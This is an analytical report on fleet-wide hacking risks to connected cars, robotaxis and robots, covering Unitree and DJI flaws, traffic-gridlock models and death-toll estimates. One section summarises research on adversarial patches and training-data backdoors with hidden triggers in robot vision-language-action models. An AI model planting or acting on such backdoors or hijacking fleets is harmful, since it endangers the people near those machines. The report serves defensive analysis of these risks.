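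Under the cap on commands, an intruder could still send two million false ones a day, enough to reach every car in 12 hours. The cap on account changes allows only 2,000 false ones a day, so an intruder who has to change an account before controlling a car would need 500 days to reach the whole fleet. In the Kia, Subaru and American 2026 tests, the researchers changed an account before they sent commands. Capping a rare step is therefore far more effective than capping a common one, and it inconveniences hardly anyone.

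The cap has to run on a separate system from the one it protects. Shah and Curry could run their own code on the login servers, so they might have been able to switch off a cap that ran there. Hughes controlled the command server itself.

Approval by two people is better suited to commands that affect many vehicles, such as an order for every robotaxi in a city to pull over. One employee requests the command, and a second must confirm it from a separate account. This guards against a stolen password, a malicious employee and an honest mistake like Rivian's. It would have done little to protect Subaru if both accounts had used the same faulty password reset, so the second person should confirm with something the website can't reset, such as a physical security key. The approval is more secure if the vehicles check both signatures themselves, as some update systems do, because then even an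 intruder who controls the server can't forge it.

Requiring a second approver causes delay. If that person is away, a robotaxi operator could miss California's two-minute limit for directing cars out of a closed area, and people could die. An operator could let one person clear a few streets, require two for anything larger, and keep both on duty around the clock. It would have to set that threshold carefully, because an intruder with one account could repeatedly issue orders that need only one approver.

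The vehicle itself can make a last check on remote commands. A car that moved by remote command only when the owner's phone was within Bluetooth range would have rejected the command from Hughes, who was on the other side of the country. Owners would lose little, since few people need to move a car they can't see. A robotaxi can't use this check because it has no owner nearby, and the company may not know its passengers. It can reject plainly unsafe instructions, such as stopping on a level crossing. But it can't distinguish a dispatcher's order to drive to a particular street from an intruder's, or detect that 4,000 other cars have received the same order.

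## Robots that share software: Unitree machines and DJI vacuum cleaners

Robots that connect to a maker's servers have the same weak points as connected cars, and researchers have found two more. Some robots can take over others nearby, and a printed pattern or tampered training data can mislead a robot policy that many machines share. Most of the security evidence concerns Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, explains that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. The long list of Unitree flaws therefore doesn't prove that other makers' robots are safer.

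### A flaw that could pass from robot to robot

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi. Every robot used the same built-in secret key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could pass as an authorised user of the others. The setup program also did not check the data it received, which let an intruder run software with full privileges.

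The four models had the same flaw because they share much of their code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, all Unitree models use software derived from one codebase, which has one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. The Texas hackers' group Austin Hackers Anonymous reports in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that all four models were vulnerable when running current software, though it lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1.

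An intruder gained complete control of the robot. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted it, but Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could hide a program that copied the robot's data and blocked new software. An infected fleet would then be much harder to repair, because an over-the-air update could not remove the program.

An infected robot could also search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. AHA! describes a scenario in which an attacker captures one robot and walks it towards others. Bluetooth usually reaches some tens of metres, which considerably limits how far such a worm can spread. Suppose 20,000 vulnerable robots are spread evenly across 4,000 buildings that are too far apart for Bluetooth. One infection could reach only the five robots in its building, so an attacker who wanted all 20,000 would have to start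 4,000 separate infections. A worm on the Jeeps' mobile network, by contrast, could have spread from a single car.

This accidental separation fails when people move robots, for example to a trade fair or a repair shop. Even an infection that spreads slowly can do its harm all at once, because infected robots with an internet connection can wait for a common signal.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. On 20 July the company indicated that a fix might take years, and it stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep their robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth, and said owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them.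 Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publication and got no answer.

Unitree responded much better to the next case. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take full control of a G1, one of which began over Bluetooth and could again spread between robots. By then the G1 apparently had its own key, but Unitree's server unlocked it for any customer without checking who owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree added the missing check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000.

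Fixing the server protected every G1 from that attack route at once. The remaining faults are in the robot's own software and take longer to remove. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that Unitree had released a fix for them. Laflamme tested the attack's spread with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how well it would spread among dozens.

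### The Go1's hidden service and other remote routes

Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, came with an undocumented remote-access service that started automatically and could be exploited from any distance. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) explains that anyone with the right access key could take complete control of a connected robot and use it to reach other devices on the owner's network. Makris and Finisterre told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023 and published their findings on 21 March 2025. Unitree cancelled the key two days later.

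SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that researchers found 1,919 robots had connected to the service at some point, but only two were still active, so an attacker that week could have controlled about 0.1% of them. Others had been reachable earlier, including robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

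Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that it had shut the service down and that its newer models had a more secure version. The newer models did not have this flaw, but six months later the same researchers published the Bluetooth flaw in four of them. The chair of the US House committee on China called the Go1 service an intentional breach of national security. Makris, who had examined it, could not say whether it was deliberate or "sloppy programming".

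Newer robots could also be reached from far away. *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at a hackers' congress in Hamburg in December 2025, described a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let the three researchers take over any G1 connected to the internet. This is more serious than the Bluetooth worm because the attacker doesn't have to be near any robot. The researchers also controlled a G1 through the unencrypted radio link to its handheld controller. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree replied that it could fix this second flaw only in its next generation of hardware. No update can fix it in the robots already sold, but an attacker must be within radio range.

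NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, a February 2026 entry in the US vulnerability database, describes another weakness, in Unitree's update channel. Outsiders could alter the update files and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appears to affect all the company's current products. No public method existed for getting such a file onto a robot without its owner's knowledge, so an attacker would have to combine this flaw with another. Proper code signing, which many carmakers use, is meant to prevent this kind of tampering.

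### One customer and thousands of vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 the public learned of a flaw in the drone maker DJI's servers that resembles Unitree's missing ownership check. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. His home-made app sent DJI's servers his robot's access token, a digital proof of identity. The servers verified that he was a customer but did not restrict him to his own robot.

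The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* gives a first-hand account of Azdoufal's laptop cataloguing about 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries in nine minutes. With DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, the total came to more than 10,000. The robots sent their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they met. Given only the serial number of a colleague's Romo, Azdoufal correctly told the reporter that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, then produced an accurate floor plan of the home.

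Azdoufal said he could also drive the robots and use their cameras and microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. The reporter saw him open live video from his own Romo without its security PIN. DJI had blocked video and movement on other people's robots before the demonstration, so The Verge could not test that part of his claim. DJI conceded that outsiders could in theory have watched live video. Azdoufal did not command thousands of robots to move, and nobody knows whether the servers could have handled those commands.

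He lived in Barcelona, but his token gave him access to DJI's servers for the United States, China and the European Union, and he could see robots in other regions. Dividing the servers by region therefore did not contain the flaw.

DJI says it found the problem itself in late January. It installed one fix on 8 February and another on 10 February, because the first had not reached all its servers. About half an hour before Azdoufal's demonstration on 10 February, DJI told The Verge that the issue was resolved. His access ended by the next morning, and owners did not have to do anything. The company told The Verge that nearly all the activity it traced came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* no longer mentions the exceptions and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

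Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers and to write the app. The flaw, a missing check, already existed, and an experienced researcher could probably have found it without AI. But Azdoufal is not a security professional and was not looking for flaws. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* warns that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit such mistakes. One case can't show how much easier, but it suggests that makers can no longer rely on an obscure communication method to keep amateurs out.

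In 2024, hackers with worse intentions took over Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist insults, according to The Verge.

### Patterns and hidden triggers that mislead a robot policy

All these intruders used a network or radio connection. Another kind of attack uses the robot's camera, so it can work on a robot that has no connection.

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model to choose their movements. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the drawer", and outputs a short movement, such as a few centimetres to the left with the gripper open. The robot makes that movement, takes new images and repeats until it has finished the task. Companies often start from a published model and adapt it with recordings of their own robot, so a weakness in the original may turn up in robots from several makers.

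An adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to disrupt how a model interprets a scene, can mislead such a model. Most earlier patches worked only on the model they were designed for. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch designed to work also on models whose design the attacker does not know. The patch transferred to other models, tasks and camera angles, and to physical robots as well as simulated ones.

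*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) extended this by using the patch's position to select the target. An attacker places the patch under an object to make the robot mishandle that object, and can change the target by moving the patch, without redesigning it. The researchers designed the pattern against one policy and tested the attack on five policies in four sets of tasks. Some were world action models, a newer type that also predicts how the scene will change. If a pattern works on several types of model, buying robots from two makers is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because both makers' robots may share a flaw, as did the programs whose programmers had all made the same geometrical mistake.

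The other method is a backdoor, a hidden response that somebody plants during training. The robot works normally until it sees a trigger. *BadVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in OpenVLA, a freely available model, and tested them with a simulated robot arm on LIBERO, a standard collection of household tasks. One trigger was a small block of pixels. The arm completed more than 95% of its tasks without the trigger, but when it was present the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, and 98.2% of the time on one set of tasks. This score is based on the fall in completed tasks, so the arm nearly always failed when it saw the trigger. A stick worked about as well, but the arm completed slightly fewer tasks when the stick was absent, 93.3% on the same set.

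Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. *AttackVLA* (2025) tried to make simulated and physical robots carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker had chosen in advance. On the physical robot, the trigger combined a blue cube with a phrase in the instruction. The phrase is a real obstacle because the attacker would have to influence what the robot's user says. *FlowHijack* (2026) avoids this by using a trigger that depends only on the state of ordinary objects, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. It includes demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, a common laboratory robot.

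An attacker may need to alter very little of the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) planted its backdoor by altering 1% of the data and hijacked whole movements in trials on a real robot. The 96 phone-packing robots pooled their experience to improve a common policy, so each would supply about 1% of the data if all contributed equally. A single compromised robot might therefore be enough to corrupt the policy for the other 95. The attack would have to be deliberate, because it needs carefully designed triggers and recordings, which an operator that checks its data might notice.

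Both kinds of weakness act like hidden defects shared by a whole fleet, except that an attacker can choose when to trigger them. One printed patch can disturb the robots in one room, but to disturb thousands at once, the attacker would have to put the pattern in front of all of them, perhaps on the packaging of a popular product. Testing would soon reveal a backdoor triggered by ordinary mugs, but one triggered by a rare object could easily survive a staged rollout, because the first robots to receive the software might never encounter that object.

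A patch or backdoor that misleads a robot's policy also leaves the robot's other safeguards in place. If a separate controller limits speed and force, the policy can send the arm to the wrong place but can't exceed those limits. An intruder with full control of the robot may be able to remove them. Laflamme says his access to the G1 would allow him to switch off its collision detection and replace its onboard AI models. The Unitree flaws therefore probably pose a greater risk of injury than attacks on robot policies, but the policy attacks are harder to fix because no single line of code is at fault.

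### How robots compare with cars

The number of humanoid robots is still small and uncertain. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites two research firms that counted 19,100 and more than 22,000 shipped worldwide, and an industry alliance that counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese industry body puts the country's shipments above 40,000. These organizations may define a humanoid differently, and the industry bodies have an interest in a high figure.

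According to heise online, the Hamburg speakers said that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s by the end of 2025. That figure is hard to believe. The research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide humanoid shipments grew by close to 300%, to 22,000, in the first half of 2026, so all makers together must have shipped only about 5,500 in the first half of 2025.

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to a later Counterpoint count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The 2015 Jeep recall alone covered about 37 times as many vehicles. But Agibot and Unitree together had about three-quarters of the humanoid market in the first half of the year, so a flaw in either company's software could reach a large share of all humanoids.

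Warehouse robots are far more numerous. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million of them. They include several types and don't all run the same policy. HumanoidMegaHub reports that one large Amazon model was running on 500 robots in December 2026. That figure is probably a better guide to how many would share a fault in that model. Many warehouse robots move shelves in areas closed to people, so a mass failure would mainly delay parcels.

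The difference between one robot and one car is even larger. A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. *ChatGPT's Best Friend* gives the Go2's weight as about 15 kilograms, and Laflamme gives the G1's as about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

| Machine | Mass | Assumed speed | Energy of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 15 kg | 3 m/s | 68 joules |
| Unitree G1 | 41 kg | 2 m/s | 82 joules |
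| Car | 2,000 kg | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 193,000 joules |

If all 38,000 humanoids were G1s walking at 2 metres per second, their combined kinetic energy would equal that of about 16 cars in city traffic. One hijacked car can kill several pedestrians within seconds, but a healthy adult can usually step away from a walking robot.

A robot can do more harm than its kinetic energy suggests, because its motors keep working after the first contact. The Hamburg team altered a G1's software so that the robot punched a test dummy hard when it heard a codeword. A humanoid can also fall on somebody. If the G1's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 200 joules, more than twice the robot's kinetic energy when walking, and could badly injure a small child.

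Robots with more skilled hands would be more dangerous, since a robot that can cook can also hold a knife or turn on a gas tap. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the vacuum maker iRobot and argues that today's humanoids will not learn such dexterity. Brooks may be wrong, and even a robot without dexterity could push somebody down a staircase.

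Robots can also get closer to people than cars can. A home robot may be in the room while its owner sleeps, and Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 to theme parks, shops and other public places. Makers of household and service robots will find it harder than warehouse operators to keep people out of the robots' reach.

People near a robot can often stop it themselves. Factory robots usually have an emergency button that cuts power to the motors through its own wiring, so it works even when an intruder controls the software. Someone can pick up a vacuum cleaner or block it with a chair. If 1,000 robots in 1,000 homes went wrong together, the people in those homes could deal with most of them at the same time without waiting for the maker. A pedestrian cannot switch off an approaching robotaxi, and when a fleet of robotaxis stops, everybody depends on the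 same recovery crews.

Legged robots are harder to stop safely, because a standing humanoid falls over when it loses power. Making it sit or kneel first is safer, but that requires working software, which an intruder may have changed. A stop button on a radio controller is also less dependable than one wired into the robot, especially if outsiders can use the same radio link. Makers could give the software a second or two to lower the robot, then have a separate circuit cut the power whether or not the robot is down.

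None of the reports on the Unitree and DJI flaws describes an injury, and there appears to be no public record of anyone hijacking a fleet of robots to hurt people. The Ecovacs attacks did frighten owners and animals. The lack of reported injuries is only mildly reassuring about humanoids, because most are less than two years old and many have worked in laboratories or at demonstrations, where trained staff are ready to switch them off.

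## Could a fleet-wide failure or hijacking kill thousands?

A fleet-wide event could kill many people in two ways. In a mass stoppage, many vehicles stop in traffic at the same time, and people die mainly because ambulances and fire engines can't reach them. In a mass collision, many vehicles crash at the same time because of an attack or a shared fault. No deaths have been reported in the Wuhan or San Francisco stoppages or in the break-ins at carmakers' servers, so estimates of the worst case have to come from simulations and arithmetic.

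Elon Musk brought the subject to wide attention in July 2017, when he warned US governors about "somebody achieving a fleet-wide hack", as quoted in SC Media's *Elon Musk*. North Dakota's governor, Doug Burgum, who had served on the boards of several software companies, asked how Tesla guarded against hackers, according to Brown, in *Elon Musk Just Revealed Why a Mass Tesla Hack is 'Impossible'*. Musk joked about a hacking prank involving Rhode Island and said that Tesla itself would not survive it.

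### How many stopped cars would block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni et al., 2019) examines how many cars an attacker would have to stop to split a city's road network into disconnected parts, but not how the attack would work. In the simulation, cars on a three-lane road follow standard equations for keeping their distance, and change lanes when that brings them and their neighbours closer to their target speeds. After 100 simulated seconds, randomly chosen cars stop suddenly and the rest try to get round them.

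The researchers tried densities from 1 to 150 cars per kilometre of lane and stopped between 0% and 100% of the cars. In almost every run, traffic either kept moving slowly or halted completely. It halted in about 85% of the runs, but that isn't the chance of gridlock in a real attack, because in many runs they stopped an unrealistically large share of the cars.

Whether traffic halted depended on the density of stopped cars and hardly at all on how many others were moving. By contrast, a normal traffic jam builds up as more cars arrive. The researchers explain this result by percolation, a physics term for the point at which separate obstacles join into a barrier across a whole system. On a road, this happens when stopped cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for another car to pass between them.

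They also derived a formula for the chance of such a barrier. Let a road have length L and ℓ lanes, with ρ stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. Let s be the smallest distance between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes, from centre to centre, that still lets another car through (14 metres in the study). If both cars are at random positions, they are closer than s with probability (s/L)(2 − s/L). A barrier needs one car from each lane and a close pair at each of the ℓ − 1 boundaries between lanes. There are about (Lρ)^ℓ ways to pick one car from each lane, so the chance of at least one barrier is

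1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ).

If a two-lane road one kilometre long has six stopped cars in each lane, there are 36 possible pairs with one car from each lane. Each pair has a 2.8% chance of blocking the road, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. With three stopped cars in each lane, there are only nine pairs, and the chance falls to 22%. Halving the number of stopped cars therefore cuts the chance of a blocked road by about two-thirds, because it reduces the number of pairs to a quarter.

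The researchers then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan, blocking each street at random with the probability the formula gave. At low densities, only small areas were cut off from the rest. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the second-largest connected area became comparable in size to the largest, so no main network linked the city any longer. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked. Hospitals and fire stations could be reached from nearly everywhere at densities below about 10, but access fell steeply once the street network had fragmented.

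Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of the number that would fit bumper to bumper, or about 30% of the cars in moderate traffic. The share that must be stopped is smaller at rush hour because there are more cars. *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, puts the rush-hour share at 20% for a complete freeze. Stopping 10% at rush hour would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

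### Testing the threshold

In the one test against real traffic, the researchers took the recorded positions of cars on a Los Angeles highway and treated a random selection as stopped. The formula predicted the resulting barriers very accurately, so real drivers evidently space themselves randomly enough for it to work. The test can't show how drivers would react to the barriers, and neither can New York's accident records, because at most about 30 accidents happen there at once.

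San Francisco's blackout suggests that far fewer stopped cars than the threshold can seriously disrupt a city. In the Manhattan model, 2,500 stopped cars usually left more than 95% of the streets open, although in one run they blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. In San Francisco, 829 Waymo cars passed through the affected area and were not all stopped at the same time, but they contributed to a 40-minute ambulance delay. Traffic there was already slow because the traffic lights were out, but the model also leaves out the jams that build up behind a partly blocked road. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, told Georgia Tech that including such effects would probably lower the threshold significantly. He also expects cities without a large grid, such as Boston and Atlanta, to do worse than Manhattan.

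Other simplifications exaggerate the danger. The formula treats every single-lane street as blocked as soon as any cars in the city have stopped, even streets with no stopped cars. At the threshold, a single-lane street 100 metres long would have 1.3 stopped cars on average, and about 27% of such streets would have none. The model also leaves out people pushing stopped cars aside or driving round them on the pavement. The true threshold is therefore probably higher than 13 in the first few minutes and lower an hour later, when the jams have spread.

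Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The study estimates that if an attacker stopped all of one company's cars at rush hour, Manhattan's road network would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up. With two companies, the chance would exceed 95%. But an attacker can't remotely stop a car that has no connection, and *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the Californian campaign group Consumer Watchdog, estimates that only about 20% of the cars then in use in the United States were connected. If that share was the same for every maker, one company's connected cars made up about 2% of traffic, far too few to break up the network. This objection gets weaker each year as older cars leave the road. Nearly all new vehicles have wireless connections, according to *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Keynote*, a 2025 speech by Simshauser,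 NHTSA's chief counsel.

An attacker who could choose where the cars stopped would need to stop fewer of them. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) used phone location records to reconstruct morning rush-hour trips in Boston. Almost 80% of the fastest routes passed through 5% of the junctions. In the paper's model, blocking those junctions filled half of the city's road space with stopped traffic within two to four hours.

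The finding about routes is convincing, but the model almost certainly exaggerates how far the jam would spread. In the model, cars keep arriving at the rush-hour rate for hours, and drivers whose route is blocked join the jam instead of finding another way or staying at home. In a test on a small grid, one blocked road eventually jammed every other road, which doesn't happen in real cities, where roads are blocked every day.

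An earlier model by the same group, described in *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017), examined what happens as automated cars replace human drivers. It assumed that automated cars react in a tenth of a second, compared with the two seconds the group measured for people. A highway full of automated cars then carried nearly 20% more traffic at its peak. When the automated cars all stopped, traffic flow fell substantially if they made up more than 10% to 20% of vehicles, a share at which they had improved traffic only slightly. A city could therefore become vulnerable to a mass stoppage well before its traffic noticeably improved. The assumed reaction time strongly affects the size of the benefit but has little effect on the vulnerability, because a stopped car blocks a lane regardless of how fast it can react.

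### Splitting the network

The researchers propose dividing a city's connected cars among separate networks. If 20 networks each served 5% of the cars, an attacker who broke into one would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up Manhattan's road network. The 2017 paper suggests ten networks. Skanda Vivek, the lead author, also told Georgia Tech that it would help if cars next to each other could not be hacked at the same time, since it takes stopped cars side by side to block a road.

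Splitting cars among separate networks reduces this risk only if each network is hard to break into. Suppose every car is connected and an attacker needs to control 20% of them, which means breaching four of the 20 networks. If each network independently has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that four or more are breached is about one in 23,000, compared with one in 100 for a single network that serves every car. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that four or more are breached is 13%, slightly higher than the 10% for a single network.

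The calculation also assumes that the networks fail independently. If they shared a flaw, as DJI's regional servers did, the result would be far too optimistic.

### Deaths from a mass stoppage

Most people in the stopped cars would be in little danger. When about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan, there were at least three collisions, and police reported no injuries. If an attacker could reach a million cars and stopped the 5% that were on the road, there would be about 1,500 collisions among those 50,000 cars at Wuhan's rate. Seven or eight people would die at the American average, which Consumer Watchdog gives as one death in about 200 crashes. The toll would be higher if many of the cars stopped in fast traffic without warning lights.

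Delays to emergency services could easily kill more. Suppose a city receives 200 life-threatening calls while its streets are blocked, and the delay kills 5% of the patients. That is ten deaths, so it would take 100 such cities, or a much longer blockage, to reach 1,000. These numbers are invented, but even if they are several times too low, a stoppage on an ordinary day would not kill thousands in one city. An earthquake or a large fire would change this, because many more people would need help within the same few hours.

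### How *Kill Switch* arrived at 3,000 deaths

Consumer Watchdog spent five months preparing *Kill Switch* with unnamed car industry engineers. More than 20 insiders took part, according to Automotive Fleet's *Connected Cars Vulnerable to Mass Cyber Attacks* (2019). *Kill Switch* compares the possible death toll of a fleet-wide hack at rush hour with that of the 11 September 2001 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people. It describes a hypothetical attacker who secretly infects cars over weeks or months and then disables their brakes and airbags at a chosen moment.

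| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars a leading maker sells in the US in one year | About 3 million | 3,000,000 cars |
| Share infected | 80% | 2,400,000 cars |
| Share on the road at the evening peak | 7% | 168,000 cars |
| Share of those that crash | 80% | 134,400 crashes |
| Deaths at the average rate | 1 in 200 crashes | 672 deaths |
| Deaths after the final adjustment | 1 for every 1,000 cars sold | 3,000 deaths |

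The comparison with 2001 depends on the last step, which raises the number of deaths per crash. Without it, the report's assumptions lead to about 670 deaths. Consumer Watchdog justifies the increase by citing the disabled airbags, the attacker's intention to do as much harm as possible, and the strain on emergency services. These are good reasons to expect more deaths per crash than usual, but Consumer Watchdog calls the new rate of one death in every 45 crashes only "reasonable to assume" and doesn't derive it.

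The number of cars is roughly right for General Motors, which sells about 2.9 million a year (17% of a market of 17 million). By the same calculation, Toyota and Ford sell about 2.5 million each. But a company's cars for one year include many models, and the Jeep researchers found that the internal messages an attacker has to imitate can differ between models. However, a model usually stays much the same for four to six years, so a flaw in one popular design could affect several years' production.

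An attacker who took over the maker's update channel could conceivably infect 80% of the cars, but malware that spreads from car to car is much less likely to reach that share. The infection would also have to stay secret, which gets harder as more cars are infected. If each infected car had a one in 100,000 chance of revealing the malware to a mechanic or a security team, a million infected cars would lead to about ten discoveries on average, and the chance of no discovery would be about one in 22,000.

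The 7% figure is the best-supported of the assumptions. It comes from an estimate that about 19 million vehicles are on American roads at the busiest time.

An 80% crash rate among the infected cars on the road is much harder to believe. The researchers could disable the Jeep's brakes only at low speed, and a collision at 10 mph rarely kills anyone inside the car. Some drivers would be waiting at a red light or have an empty road ahead, and others could slow down with the engine or the parking brake. An attacker who also controlled steering and acceleration at high speed could cause far more crashes, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that on a fleet.

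Consumer Watchdog proposes that every car have a 50-cent switch that physically disconnects it from the internet. The switch would do little in the report's own scenario, because the malware would already be in the car and could be set to act at a fixed time. Consumer Watchdog thinks the switch would be most useful after an attack, when owners could disconnect their cars and drive again without waiting for every maker to prove that its network was safe. This would be a real benefit for private cars with drivers.

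### An open estimate

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Let N be the number of vehicles whose driving controls an attacker can reach, m the share of them moving at the time, c the share of moving vehicles that the attacker can make crash, and d the average number of deaths per crash. The expected number of deaths is

N × m × c × d.

The inputs here are invented. If a million private cars were reachable, 5% were moving, 20% of those crashed, and each crash caused an average of 0.05 deaths, ten times the ordinary American rate, then 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 500 people would die. A robotaxi fleet of Waymo's size in November 2026 would have 4,488 vehicles. If 60% were moving and 10% of those crashed, with the same average deaths per crash, about 13 people would die.

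The crash rate might be higher for robotaxis, since there is nobody on board to brake. If 80% of the moving robotaxis crashed, the estimate would be 108 deaths. If all of them crashed, it would be 135.

The next table starts from the private-car estimate of 500 deaths and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Deaths | High value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles reached (N) | 10,000 | 5 | 3,000,000 | 1,500 |
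| Share moving (m) | 1% | 100 | 7% | 700 |
| Share made to crash (c) | 1% | 25 | 80% | 2,000 |
| Deaths per crash (d) | 0.005 | 50 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

*The high values for the first three inputs and the low value for deaths per crash come from Kill Switch. The rest are guesses.*

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges contribute most to its uncertainty. The number of vehicles reached varies by a factor of 300, the share made to crash by a factor of 80, and the share moving by a factor of only seven. The estimate ranges from practically zero deaths with all four low values to 16,800 with all four high ones. This range is too wide to settle whether an attack would kill thousands, but the estimate does show that an attacker would need to control the brakes or steering in something like a million vehicles, at speeds where crashes kill. Researchers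 have remotely affected the brakes of only a few models, so for most cars on the road there is no evidence that c is above zero.

The inputs also affect one another. More crashes mean more deaths per crash, because hospitals fill up and ambulances get stuck. But if the crashes began over several minutes, drivers who heard about the first ones might pull over.

The number of deaths per crash, d, is also an average over crashes in which nobody aimed the vehicle at people. An attacker who could steer a vehicle into a crowd might kill several people with it, which would raise d above one. A small fleet could then do much more harm than the estimate of 13 suggests. The attacker would have to control the vehicle's path, not just disable something, and robotaxis' obstacle detection would have to fail or be switched off.

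Most of these figures are small compared with the number of deaths from ordinary driving. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 16,750 deaths on American roads in the first half of 2026, or about 93 a day. At that rate, ordinary driving would match the death toll of the hypothetical attack on private cars in five to six days, that of the attack on robotaxis in a little over three hours, and Consumer Watchdog's figure of 3,000 in about 32 days. An attack that killed 3,000 people once every ten years would add an average of 300 deaths a year, less than 1% of the 36,640 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

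That comparison is a poor argument for neglecting security, though, since an attacker who succeeded once could try again with whatever flaws remained.

### Why sceptics doubt it

The sceptics' case is strongest against the mass-collision scenario. Carscoops' July 2026 article *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* argues that an attacker would have to defeat several layers of security to reach the driving controls, and even then probably couldn't drive the car as a person does. It says a more realistic danger is that police cars, buses and delivery vans won't start. It also points out that carmakers can send security fixes to millions of cars overnight over the air.

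Variety among cars also limits an attack. Consumer Watchdog concedes that an attack on one make would probably not work on others, and that every carmaker has less than 20% of the American market. Most cars still have a driver who can steer or brake. When somebody discovers an attack, the carmaker or the mobile network can often block its route quickly, as Sprint did after the Jeep demonstration and Tesla did within hours in 2017.

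There is also no known case of anyone remotely crashing a fleet of vehicles, more than a decade after the Jeep demonstration. Simshauser told vehicle-security specialists that their work had "avoided major vehicle-related cyber incidents", and that most of the incidents NHTSA reviews may not pose an imminent risk on a large scale. He was thanking the industry, so he was probably being generous, but NHTSA would probably know of a serious attack on American cars.

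Criminals have, however, gained the power to stop cars. *How to hack a self-driving car* (Ornes, 2020) describes a hacker known as L&M, who in April 2019 reported breaking into GPS tracking apps for tens of thousands of cars whose owners had never changed the default password. The hacker could turn the cars off. PCA Cyber Security (2026), which sells security to carmakers, reports that attackers broke into a company that provides cars' online services in early 2026, and that owners could not unlock or start their cars through the app for up to two weeks. Owners with an ordinary key could presumably still drive. Neither attack reached steering or brakes, but both affected many vehicles through one weak point.

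### What attackers want and can do

Lack of motive may explain the absence of a mass attack better than good security does. Consumer Watchdog argues that most hackers want money, and that crashing cars isn't profitable. A mass attack would appeal mainly to terrorists and hostile states, who attack rarely and would have strong reason to save a useful vulnerability for one large attack. If this is right, a long period without attacks is weak evidence of safety, because we would expect one whether or not a mass attack was possible.

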